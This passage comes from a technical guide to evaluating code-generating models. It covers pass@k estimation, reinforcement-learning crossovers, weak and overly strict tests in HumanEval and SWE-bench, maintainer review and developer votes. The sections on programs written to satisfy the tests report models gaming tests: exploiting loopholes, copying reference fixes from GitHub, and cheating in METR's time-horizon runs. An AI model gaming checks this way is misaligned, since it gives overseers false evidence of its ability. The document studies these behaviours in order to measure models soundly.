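The plug-in formula underestimates pass@5 on average. If the model's true success rate on the problem is exactly 0.3, its true pass@5 is 0.832. The formula gives this value when $c = 3$, but the evaluator doesn't know the true rate, and $c$ changes from one batch of ten to the next. A batch with one success gives an estimate of 0.41, and a batch with five gives 0.97. These average only 0.69, because two fewer successes lower the estimate by more than two extra successes raise it. Over all possible batches of ten, the plug-in formula averages 0.760.

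The estimate from counting draws averages exactly 0.832. The n programs are independent, so any k of them are a fair trial of k attempts, and the formula averages over every such trial. The estimate for a single problem can still be well off, as 0.917 is here, but unlike the plug-in formula's bias, those errors cancel over many problems. The bias also shrinks as n grows, so taking 50 samples instead of 10 would raise the same model's plug-in score from 0.760 to 0.818, and a team could appear to have improved its model just by sampling more.

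### Samples and temperature

The number of samples must be at least k. Chen and colleagues used 200 samples for k up to 100. As with repeated runs of a judge, more samples don't make up for having few problems. On HumanEval, each problem accounts for 0.6 percentage points of the score.

Temperature has a large effect on pass@k. At temperature zero, a model writes nearly the same program every time, so extra attempts add almost nothing. A higher temperature makes the programs more varied, but each one is less likely to be correct. For a version of Codex with 679 million parameters, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100.

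The best sampling temperature can also change with fine-tuning. Codex-S, a version of Codex fine-tuned further on correct standalone functions, did best at slightly higher temperatures than Codex for every k above 1, possibly because its programs were less varied. Comparing two models at one temperature may therefore favour the model that temperature suits better. A fairer method is to choose a temperature for each model and each k on a separate set of problems, then report the temperatures used.

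Many papers instead report pass@1 from a single program generated at temperature zero. This score measures the model's most likely answer, so it can differ from pass@1 averaged over many samples. Some models can't be run at temperature zero. Jadhav and colleagues had to run o3-mini at temperature 1, while they ran their other models at zero.

### Which k, and who picks the program

Pass@k with a large k is useful only if something can find the passing program. An autocomplete tool that shows one suggestion needs a good pass@1. Pass@100 measures how often a system would succeed if it wrote 100 programs and could always pick a passing one if there was one.

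Codex-S's score on HumanEval depends heavily on how one program is chosen from its samples. It solved 37.7% of problems with one sample each. When the researchers sampled 100 programs per problem and used the benchmark's own tests to choose one, it solved 77.5%. When they instead chose the program with the highest average token log-probability, which a user could do without tests, it solved 44.5%.

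Filtering programs with a few example tests can recover much of the difference between pass@1 and pass@100. APPS problems come with three example inputs and their correct outputs. Chen and colleagues sampled 1,000 Codex programs for each introductory problem and kept those that passed the examples. A program drawn from those was correct 22.8% of the time, compared with 4.1% without filtering, and this was higher than the unfiltered pass@100 of 20.2%.

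Some uses need every attempt to work, such as an automated system that runs whatever program it gets. The evaluator can then estimate the probability that all k attempts pass, by counting draws made up entirely of passing programs:

$$\text{all } k \text{ pass} = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

A model that solves a problem 80% of the time has a pass@5 of 0.9997 on it, but only a 33% chance of passing all five attempts. Pass@k rises with k while the chance of passing every attempt falls, so anyone reporting a result for "five attempts" has to specify which measure they used.

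### How tuning can raise one score and lower the other

Suppose a model solves each problem with probability 0.1 before tuning, and after tuning it always solves half the problems and never solves the rest.

| k | Starting model, pass@k | Tuned model, pass@k | Starting model, all k pass | Tuned model, all k pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.000001 | 0.50 |
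| 7 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.0000001 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.50 | practically 0 | 0.50 |

Although tuning raised the model's pass@1 fivefold, the starting model has the higher pass@k from k = 7 onward. The tuned model is therefore far better for anyone who uses one program at a time, but much worse for a system that can make 50 attempts and check them with good tests.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, reported this kind of crossover in real models. They studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses no preference labels and instead rewards a correct final answer or a program that passes its tests. As they trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths, some of its scores on unseen problems rose while others fell.

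| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

They found similar curves for code, with a 7-billion-parameter model on three benchmarks and with DeepCoder, a 14-billion-parameter model, on one. They concluded that this training makes a model find solutions more efficiently but doesn't teach it to solve new problems. The problem-by-problem evidence for code is weaker than that conclusion suggests. On a stretch of about 50 problems, the smaller model solved 23 at least once before training. After training, it solved 20, losing four and gaining one, a difference that chance could easily produce.

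By contrast, *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that DeepCoder stays ahead of the same starting model on the same benchmark at every k tested. Both results could be right, because the 2026 paper used 20 samples per problem, which limited k to 20, and Yue and colleagues typically saw starting models catch up when k was in the tens or hundreds.

A reported crossover can also result from noise or the length limit. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, Yang (2026) re-examined nine publicly released maths models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used. Only one showed a statistically supported crossover, and only narrowly; none did after a correction for testing several models. The models may still have crossovers, since small losses are hard to detect.

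The length limit changed the result for one 1.5-billion-parameter model tested on the same 1,000 problems. There was no crossover at 8,000 tokens, an uncertain one at 16,000 and a statistically supported one at 32,000. At the lowest limit, 30.6% of the starting model's answers were cut off, compared with 12.2% of the trained model's, so part of the trained model's apparent advantage came from writing shorter answers. On new problems at the highest limit, two small models had real crossovers, somewhere between about 11 and 63 attempts, while two 7-billion-parameter models showed no statistically supported loss.

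Yang traces the real losses to the 2% to 3% of problems on which training led the model to repeat one wrong answer. These problems barely affect pass@1 but greatly affect pass@k when k is large. If the success rate on a problem falls from 1% to 0.01%, pass@1 drops by less than one percentage point, while pass@256 drops from 92% to 2.5%.

Even a real fall in pass@256 doesn't prove that a model learned nothing new. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, found that some maths problems became solvable during training, but more stopped being solvable. Most of the losses came late. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%, while pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model solved none of a family of puzzles in 128 attempts each, then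 solved all of them after training in stages. This result is a clear counterexample to the idea that reinforcement learning can only sharpen existing abilities, though it covers only one narrow family of tasks.

*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that early training narrows what a model can solve and prolonged training widens it, nearly the reverse of the pattern in Chen and Zheng's experiment. Training length alone therefore doesn't predict the outcome. Whether the model can almost solve the training problems probably matters more.

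The choice of k can also decide which of two tuned models looks better. Li and colleagues compared two rewards for training code models, one for passing every test and one for the share of tests passed. In one comparison, the share-of-tests reward led by 0.3 points at pass@1 but trailed by 2.0 at pass@16. It trailed at pass@16 in all four comparisons, by 1.7 to 2.3 points. Reporting only pass@1 would have missed this more consistent difference.

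### Code models trained on preferences

The evidence is weaker for preference tuning itself. In *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026) took code models that had already learned to follow instructions and tuned them with DPO and with KTO, which learns from single outputs marked good or bad. The table gives the share of problems solved at temperature zero. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are sets of short Python tasks with extra tests, and LiveCodeBench uses contest problems.

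| Model | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, starting model | 79.9% | 61.9% | 10.0% |
| With DPO | 81.1% | 63.0% | 11.2% |
| With KTO | 83.5% | 62.4% | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, starting model | 71.3% | 64.0% | 12.7% |
| With DPO | 72.6% | 64.3% | 12.7% |
| With KTO | 72.6% | 64.0% | 12.7% |

With DPO, each model solves two more of the 164 HumanEval+ problems, which is too few to rule out chance. KTO lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's MBPP+ score from 55.6% to 54.2%, and a variant of DPO cut its LiveCodeBench score from 5.2% to 1.9%. The researchers' own method, which also tests each function separately, raised the 3B model's LiveCodeBench score by 2.7 percentage points, from 10.0% to 12.7%, which they report as a 27% improvement.

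These results use one program per problem, so they can't show what happened at larger k. There is some reason to expect a loss, because *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025), which tested creative writing, reports that preference tuning often makes a model's outputs less varied. But not every kind of tuning causes a loss. Codex-S, which learned from correct programs without any comparisons, beat Codex by an average of 6.5 points at pass@1 and 15.1 points at pass@100. To find out, an evaluator has to sample from the starting and tuned models and plot pass@k against k for both.

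### Keeping the tests held out

A model that has seen a problem's solution may reproduce it without being able to solve similar problems. Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval by hand for this reason. Their models had trained on much of GitHub, where more than ten public repositories contained solutions to contest problems that also appear in APPS. But HumanEval has been public since 2021, so it is no longer safely held out for recent models.

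HumanEval+ is also close to its ceiling, so it has little room left to show an improvement. In *CARM* (2026), the same 9-billion-parameter model, trained in two ways, scored 92.3% and 94.1% on HumanEval+, but 44.5% and 51.2% on a version of LiveCodeBench. The gap between the benchmarks doesn't prove that the model had seen HumanEval, since LiveCodeBench's contest problems are harder.

LiveCodeBench records when each problem appeared, so an evaluator can test a model only on problems published after its training data ends. Li and colleagues trained on 880 problems dated up to 4 January 2025 and tested on 175 added in a later release, which run to April 2025. This keeps the test problems out of their own training, but a starting model released after those dates could already have been trained on them, so the cut-off has to cover every stage of training. The test set also becomes less useful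 for newer models, since one built in 2026 could have trained on all 175 problems.

Another option is to write new problems and keep them private. Testing a commercial model still sends the prompts to its developer, so the tests and reference solutions should stay on the evaluator's own machines. Keeping the problems private also doesn't prevent the selection bias seen on Chatbot Arena if a team uses them to pick the best of many model versions.

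A sudden drop in scores on problems published after a model's training cut-off is one sign that it saw earlier problems in training. Suppose a model solves 60% of the problems published before the cut-off and 40% of those published after it. The later problems may just be harder. But if a second model with a later cut-off solves 58% and 55% of the same two groups, difficulty explains little of the drop and exposure becomes more likely. Other signs are that a model can continue a problem's text word for word, copies odd variable names from the published solution, or fails when someone changes a detail that shouldn't matter. A model that passes these checks may still have seen the problems, for example by training on a paraphrase.

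Test problems seen during earlier training affect both the starting model and the tuned model, so some of the effect cancels when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other. Test problems in the preference data affect only the tuned model, so their full effect appears as a gain. The tuning team has the preference data, which is usually much smaller than the pretraining text, so it can search every prompt and program for matches with the test problems before tuning starts.

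## Checking that the tests accept right code and reject wrong code

Tests can be wrong in two ways. A *false pass* is wrong code that the tests accept, and a *false fail* is right code that they reject. Suppose a model writes one program for each of 100 problems, and careful reading shows that 60 of the programs are right.

| | Tests accept | Tests reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right programs | 54 | 6 (false fails) | 60 |
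| Wrong programs | 10 (false passes) | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 64 | 36 | 100 |

The false fails lower pass@1 by 6 points and the false passes raise it by 10, so the measured score is 64% when the true one is 60%. A measured score can be close to the true one even when the tests are poor, because the two errors partly cancel.

Wrongly rejected and wrongly accepted programs don't cancel out in the measured gain from tuning. These tests reject 10% of right programs and accept 25% of wrong ones. If tuning raises the number of right programs from 60 to 70 out of 100, the measured score rises from 64% to 70.5%, a gain of 6.5 points instead of 10. As long as both error rates stay the same, the measured gain is the true gain multiplied by 1 − 0.10 − 0.25, or 0.65.

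False passes inflate pass@k more as k grows, because pass@k needs only one accepted program. If a model can't solve a problem, but each wrong attempt has a 2% chance of passing, its pass@1 on that problem is 2% and its pass@100 is 87%. Extra attempts do less to offset false fails. If the tests require a function name that isn't in the problem statement, a hundred correct programs that use other names will all fail.

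### Strengthening the tests

The earlier example, a function for the second-largest distinct number in a list, had 3, 1, 2 as its only test. To strengthen the tests, an evaluator first generates more inputs, including awkward ones such as 5, 5, 4. The evaluator then runs a trusted solution on each input and uses its outputs as the right answers. Finally, the evaluator makes copies of the trusted solution, each with one deliberate mistake, and checks whether the tests reject them.

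| Program | Output for 3, 1, 2 | Output for 5, 5, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted solution | 2 | 4 |
| Fault: counts duplicates separately | 2 | 5 |
| Fault: returns the second-smallest | 2 | 5 |
| Fault: returns the largest | 3 | 5 |

The new test catches all three faults, including the two that the original test misses. If an altered copy of the program still passes, either the tests lack an input that would reveal the change or the change doesn't affect what the program does.

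In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) strengthened HumanEval's tests with a system called EvalPlus. They gave ChatGPT each problem's reference solution and had it write about 30 inputs. Software then generated up to 1,000 more by making small changes to these, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. For 83 of the 164 problems, the researchers also wrote rules for what counts as a valid input, so that correct programs wouldn't fail because of invalid ones. The average number of tests per problem rose from 9.6, by their count, to 764.

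HumanEval's own tests accepted one program that the new tests rejected. The program was supposed to return the common elements of two lists in sorted order, but it sorted them and then converted the result to a set, which doesn't preserve order.

The reference solutions used to generate expected outputs need checking too. Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of HumanEval's reference solutions. One treated 31 December 1999 as an invalid date because it was missing a pair of brackets. If that solution had generated the expected outputs, every correct program would have failed a test on that date.

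On the new tests, GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2% and ChatGPT's from 73.2% to 63.4%. The largest proportional fall among the 26 models was 19% at pass@1 and 29% at pass@100, which fits with false passes accumulating over many attempts. Two open models that had scored no higher than ChatGPT on the old tests beat it on the new ones, though one by only two problems. The results are now dated, but the method is still in use.

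The researchers also tried to find a much smaller set of tests that would work just as well, which shows what kind of test catches real mistakes. They kept HumanEval's own tests and added only those needed to meet a particular goal.

| Added tests chosen to | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|
| (none added) | 88.4% |
| Run every branch of the code that the full set runs | 86.0% |
| Catch the same planted faults as the full set | 82.9% |
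| Catch the same wrong programs by other models | 78.7% |
| (full set) | 76.2% |

Tests that ran every branch of the code caught few of GPT-4's mistakes. Tests that detected planted faults caught more, and tests that detected other models' real mistakes caught the most. An evaluator who keeps the wrong programs from earlier models can use them to check new tests.

### The design of SWE-bench

HumanEval tasks require single functions, while SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can fix problems in large existing projects. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), each task comes from one of 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. It pairs an issue (a public bug report or request) with the pull request that resolved it (a proposed code change, here with tests included).

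The model gets the issue and the code as it was before the fix, but not the tests. It submits a *patch*, a set of changes to the code. Some tests fail before the fix and should pass after it. Others pass both before and after the fix and check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The patch has to pass both kinds of test.

Developers wrote these tests to confirm one particular fix, not to separate every right fix from every wrong one. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three reviewers for each, and released the 500 without major problems as SWE-bench Verified. SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor with 731 public tasks in several programming languages, adds written requirements to each issue.

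### Wrong patches that pass

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, ran each project's complete tests on passing patches from three tools on SWE-bench Verified, and on average 7.8% failed. The researchers then had a language model write tests to find differences between each patch and the developers' fix, and found some in 29.6% of patches. A difference isn't necessarily a mistake, so they examined 77 of those patches by hand and judged 28.6% certainly wrong. From this they estimate that 11% of passing patches are wrong, which inflates the tools' scores by about 6 points.

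In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with tests that were too weak, and 92 wrong patches among the 584 that had passed them. Another 79 wrong patches had passed because the benchmark's software misread the test logs. In one case it recorded a comment as a test name.

A later study, *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), found many more false passes. It had GPT-5 write new tests for each issue, then add tests for relevant lines of code that none had yet run. GPT-5 also wrote patches with realistic faults, which passed the existing tests but handled the issue wrongly, and added tests to reject them. The new tests rejected 2,184 (20%) of the 11,041 previously passing patches from the 30 leading systems. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place.

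The tests from *UTBoost* rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches. A low estimate of the false-pass rate may therefore mean only that the new tests weren't strict enough. Harder tasks don't necessarily have better tests either. On 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, scores fell by an average of 16.5 points.

Stricter tests can also reject correct patches. *SWE-ABS* inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found that, in 53 tasks, some tests required behaviour specific to the reference fix. It corrected these tests before calculating the results above. It calls 53 out of 500 a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but as *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out, this is the share of tasks affected, not the share of patches wrongly rejected. Without those 53 tasks, the new tests still reject 1,683 patches, or 15% of the total.

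Whether a test is right to reject a patch can depend on how one reads the issue. One task is to change how Django, a web framework, passes a database password to another program. The developers' fix first converts the password to text. Twenty-five patches didn't do this, but they passed because the original test used only a text password. The new test uses other types as well and rejects all 25. But the issue, as the paper summarises it, doesn't mention passwords of other types, so a strict reader could say that the new test adds a requirement.

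### Right patches that fail

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. OpenAI concluded that at least 59.4% of the problems had tests or descriptions so flawed that the problems were extremely difficult or impossible to solve. In 35.5%, the tests accepted only fixes written in a particular way, and in 18.8% they checked for something that wasn't in the description.

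One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue. A correct patch that gives the function a different name fails before any test runs. In another task, the developers fixed three issues at once, but models were given only one. They often fixed that issue and failed the tests for the other two.

The figure of 59.4% covers only the problems OpenAI audited. It chose ones that a model had trouble with, and impossible problems are bound to be common among those. OpenAI found 82 flawed problems, which is 16% of the benchmark's 500, and there may be more among the 362 it didn't audit. Brand and Denain (2025) had given a lower estimate of 5% to 10% in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*. They examined 40 of the 85 tasks that five leading systems all failed, and judged 14 invalid.

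OpenAI also found signs that models had seen some of the problems in training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the developers' fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Overly strict tests can therefore reward memorisation, because a model that has memorised the original fix can supply a name that other models have no way to infer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. On one of them, it mentioned in its reasoning the version of Django that introduced the unstated parameter.

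OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that advice in July 2026 after a second audit. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decisions, confirming 200 as broken (27.4% of all tasks). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI puts the overall share at about 30%. The true share could be higher, since neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter passed.

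Models can pass some broken tasks. OpenAI reports that the best score on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3%. If 30% of tasks are broken, the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some faults make passing easier, such as tests that check too little, which the engineers named as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks. A model may also have guessed what the tests required or seen the fix before.

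OpenAI conducted both audits and has an interest in the results. It released SWE-bench Verified and chose the problems for the first audit based on its own model's failures, which look less serious if the tests are at fault. Two later studies by other groups also find many faulty tasks.

In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) asked two judge models whether every reasonable correct fix would pass a task's tests. The models were given the task's description and tests but not the developers' fix. Both models answered no for 23% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% in SWE-Bench Pro. On tasks with known labels, the pair flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and 4% of those without. The 4% figure is probably too low for ordinary tasks, because nearly every leading system had solved the tasks used to calculate it. Some of the labels for overly strict tests came from OpenAI's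 2024 review, so the study isn't entirely independent of OpenAI.

To measure how these tests affect scores, Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen them and regraded 2,186 patches that had failed. Of these, 61% passed, which would raise the scores of the 30 leading systems by 7 to 12 points. Some of those patches may be wrong, because loosening the tests of tasks that neither judge had flagged also made 29% of failed patches pass. If all the newly passing patches are correct, the average rise is about 9 points, compared with an average fall of 14.6 points in *SWE-ABS*. The two corrections would then partly cancel in the average score on SWE-bench Verified, but not necessarily in any one system's score.

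The other study, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), comes from SWE-Bench Pro's makers at Scale AI and from the company Reflection AI. They repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, together 66% of the benchmark. Many repairs changed only how the grading software ran the tests, so the 66% isn't the share of tasks that gave wrong results. In 156 tasks (21%), the tests contradicted the instructions or required something the instructions didn't state.

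Any evaluator can copy the researchers' check on repaired instructions. An engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference fix wrote a solution from the new instructions alone, and the researchers kept the repair only if that solution passed the hidden tests. One success doesn't prove that every right solution will pass, but a failure often reveals an unstated requirement. They also confirmed that, for every task, the reference fix passed the tests and an empty patch failed. This takes little effort and catches the worst faults.

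### Programs written to satisfy the tests

Some programs pass because the model wrote them to satisfy the tests rather than do the task. These are also false passes, but unlike accidental ones, they can become more common through training. If the reward depends on passing tests, a program that only satisfies the tests gets the same reward as one that works.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) trained several models in an environment built to study how models exploit tests, then evaluated them on HumanEval. Between 5% and 40% of the solutions that passed the tests visible to the model seemed designed to exploit those tests. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had the highest rate, up from 4% before training. Part of such a model's measured gain from training would be false, which is a strong reason to use held-out tests.

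How often models do this varies enormously between studies.

| Study | Setting | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| *ImpossibleBench* (2025) | Coding tasks with no honest way to pass | Leading models frequently cheat, and stronger ones generally do so more |
| *EvilGenie* (2025) | Clear and ambiguous coding problems | Far more common on ambiguous problems; falling over time among Anthropic's reasoning models |
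| *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) | Tasks in which models use tools | 0% to 13.9%, depending on the model |
| *BAITBENCH* (2026) | Machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts | 20.8% to 76.1%, depending on the model |

Claude Opus 4.5 has a rate of 0% in the third study, and its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, has the highest rate in the fourth. The difference probably reflects the tasks more than a sudden change between versions, since the fourth study deliberately put a shortcut in each task. A model that can solve most problems honestly may still cheat on an impossible one, which could explain why the first two studies seem to disagree about whether stronger models cheat more. *EvilGenie* raises the possibility that cheating is moving to harder tasks instead of disappearing.

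The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) advises against combining such rates into a single number. It recommends reporting whether the model could inspect the tests or scoring code, how many runs there were, what counted as an exploit, and whether the behaviour continued once the loophole was closed. Instructing the model not to exploit the tests isn't enough, since a prompt that stressed valid solutions lowered the rate by only 6 points in *BAITBENCH*.

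### Deciding how to count them

A model that cheats on a task may also be able to solve it without cheating. While repairing SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied the reference fix from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of them, so counting all 351 as successes or all as failures would have misrepresented its ability.

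The choice can decide the result. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids.

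| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | (beyond METR's reliable range) |

The same attempts by the same model give results that differ by a factor of more than 20. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

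The same choice can decide whether tuning appears to help. Suppose a starting model and a tuned model each attempt 100 problems.

| | Starting model | Tuned model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved honestly | 52 | 50 | |
| Passed by cheating | 3 | 20 | |
| Failed | 45 | 30 | |
| Score if cheating counts as failure | 52% | 50% | −2 points |
| Score if cheating is left out | 54% | 63% | +9 points |
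| Score if cheating counts as success | 55% | 70% | +15 points |

The evaluator should decide how to count cheating before seeing any results, apply that rule to both models, and report how many passes came from cheating. Counting cheating as failure is the safest default, because a user gets no working program from it. Where possible, the evaluator should also close the loophole and run both models again. The research organisation Epoch AI says on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that it cuts off network access and deletes the part of each project's history that contains the developers' fix. If the tuned model solves 60 problems without cheating in the rerun, it has made a real gain of about 8 points, which its 20 suspicious passes had obscured.

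## Comparing test results with human and model review of code

A patch can pass every test and still be unacceptable to a project's maintainers, because it is hard to read, ignores their conventions or breaks something the tests don't cover. Human reviewers and judge models can catch these faults, but they sometimes approve code that doesn't work.

### The METR maintainer study

On SWE-bench Verified, a patch only has to pass the tests, but in a real project a maintainer also has to agree to merge it into the main code. In March 2026, METR reported how often test results and maintainers' decisions differ. Four active maintainers reviewed 296 patches by AI agents much as they would review any contribution. Two work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx, and one on the testing tool pytest. The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues and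 came from five models, the newest being Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

METR didn't tell the maintainers where each patch came from. It also included 47 patches that human developers had written and the projects had originally merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, although on average they rated them as 90% of the way to being mergeable. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%.

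After this scaling, acceptance was on average 24.2 percentage points below the test score, compared with 34.9 points without it. These gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of issues, and that maintainers accepted its patches on about 23%, or 33% after scaling. METR says maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches even after allowing for noise, but the share implied by these averages is closer to 42%.

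The scaling adds uncertainty that METR's intervals leave out. With only 47 human patches, the true baseline could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points. The gap also ranged from 18 points on scikit-learn to 43 on pytest. With only one or two maintainers per project, it is unclear whether a large gap reflects a demanding project or a demanding reviewer.

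Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the patch didn't fix the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's standards. How often they gave each reason varied by model. Maintainers accepted more patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet also had more patches that passed the tests without fixing the issue. Claude 4 Opus had 60 passing patches to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 51, yet acceptance barely rose, because many patches that would once have failed the tests now passed them but were rejected for poor quality.

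The study's setup put the models at a disadvantage in some ways. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually revises a patch after feedback. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems, so it doesn't present the gap as a limit on what the models can do. The maintainers also worked without continuous integration, the automatic tests and style checks that a project runs on each proposed change.

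The study is lenient in one respect, because METR asked maintainers to ignore whether a patch came with its own tests. *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair* (2026) reports that code owners who reviewed one system's bug fixes strongly preferred those that came with a test reproducing the bug.

METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. To check this, it had them review 31 failing patches covering 27 issues, and they found a valid patch for only one issue. The sample wasn't random, and with so few issues the true share could be almost one in five. Other audits of SWE-bench Verified found overly strict tests in a larger share of tasks.

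The results may not hold for newer models. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, Joel Becker, one of the researchers, argued that even two- to tenfold gaps close fast when AI capabilities double every three to six months. The study can't settle this. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when the analysis includes only models that led the field at release.

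### What the tests leave out

Code can pass its tests while ignoring the user's instructions. For example, a user might ask for a function that calculates Fibonacci numbers with a for loop and get a recursive one. In *SWE-IF*, Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured this with 30 instructions that software can check, such as a maximum line length, a limit on the number of branches in a function or a particular documentation format. They added five instructions to each problem in two existing benchmarks. The best of 31 models followed all five on only 47% of problems in one benchmark and 41% in the other. The added instructions also lowered pass@1 by an average of about 6% of its original value, although they didn't change what the programs had to do.

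An evaluator can run such checks alongside the tests with almost no extra effort. But code with short lines and few branches can still be hard to read, and a style checker won't detect that the project already has a function for the same job. Someone who knows the codebase has to check for these problems.

GitHub records thousands of decisions on agents' patches, but the merge rate is not a reliable substitute for a review study because it reflects many things besides quality. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) examined 8,106 proposed fixes and linked failure to merge with workflow and timing as well as failing tests. In a sample of 306 rejected fixes, *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that the most common reason was lost relevance, ahead of poor implementation. In 17.3% of cases, the proposal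 had been inactive for a long time.

A merge also doesn't show that anyone checked the code thoroughly. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) reports that developers merged 73.5% of the changes it studied, many of which introduced new warnings from a standard code checker. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looked at agents' fixes for slow or wasteful code. Only one in nine fixes included a test of the performance problem, and the researchers found no evidence that fixes with tests were more likely to be merged.

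Reviewers also treat code differently when they know a model wrote it. In a survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 79.5% of respondents said they would probably accept tests added by a human without further explanation if the automatic checks passed, but 61.5% said the same of tests added by an AI. An evaluator who compares a model's code with human code should therefore hide from reviewers who wrote it, as METR did.

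### Human votes on code

*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected votes from developers during their ordinary work. Its code editor extension shows developers two models' completions of their code in random order, and accepting one counts as a vote. Over three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes on ten models.

The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.62 with Chatbot Arena's coding ranking, but between −0.15 and 0.10 with three benchmarks that use fixed problems. This suggests that pass rates predict developers' votes poorly, but the evidence is weak. With at most ten models, a measured correlation of 0.10 is compatible with a true value from about −0.6 to 0.7.

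The kind of task probably explains part of the difference. Algorithm problems, which dominate many benchmarks, made up only 18% of the developers' tasks. Twenty-eight of 90 win rates differed by more than 16.6 points between those problems and work on websites and servers, while only 6 differed that much between Python and other languages. Evaluators should therefore worry more about matching users' tasks than their programming languages.

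The median vote came seven seconds after the completions appeared. That is enough time to see which one looks right but hardly enough to test either, so a completion with a subtle bug could easily win.

Earlier studies cited in *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) show that people often misjudge whether code is correct if they haven't run it. *BigCodeArena* tries to prevent this by running both programs before users vote. Users can play the resulting game, click through the web page or edit the code. The site shows the results only when both are ready, so that speed doesn't influence the vote. The researchers collected more than 14,000 conversations and kept 4,731 votes from those with at least two turns in which the code had run.

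Zhong and colleagues found that a combination of pass rates and instruction-following scores matched models' ratings from Chatbot Arena's coding votes better than either measure alone. If they chose the weights using the same ratings, though, the combination was almost certain to do at least as well as either measure, so the result needs confirming on other models.

### Votes, pass rates and productivity

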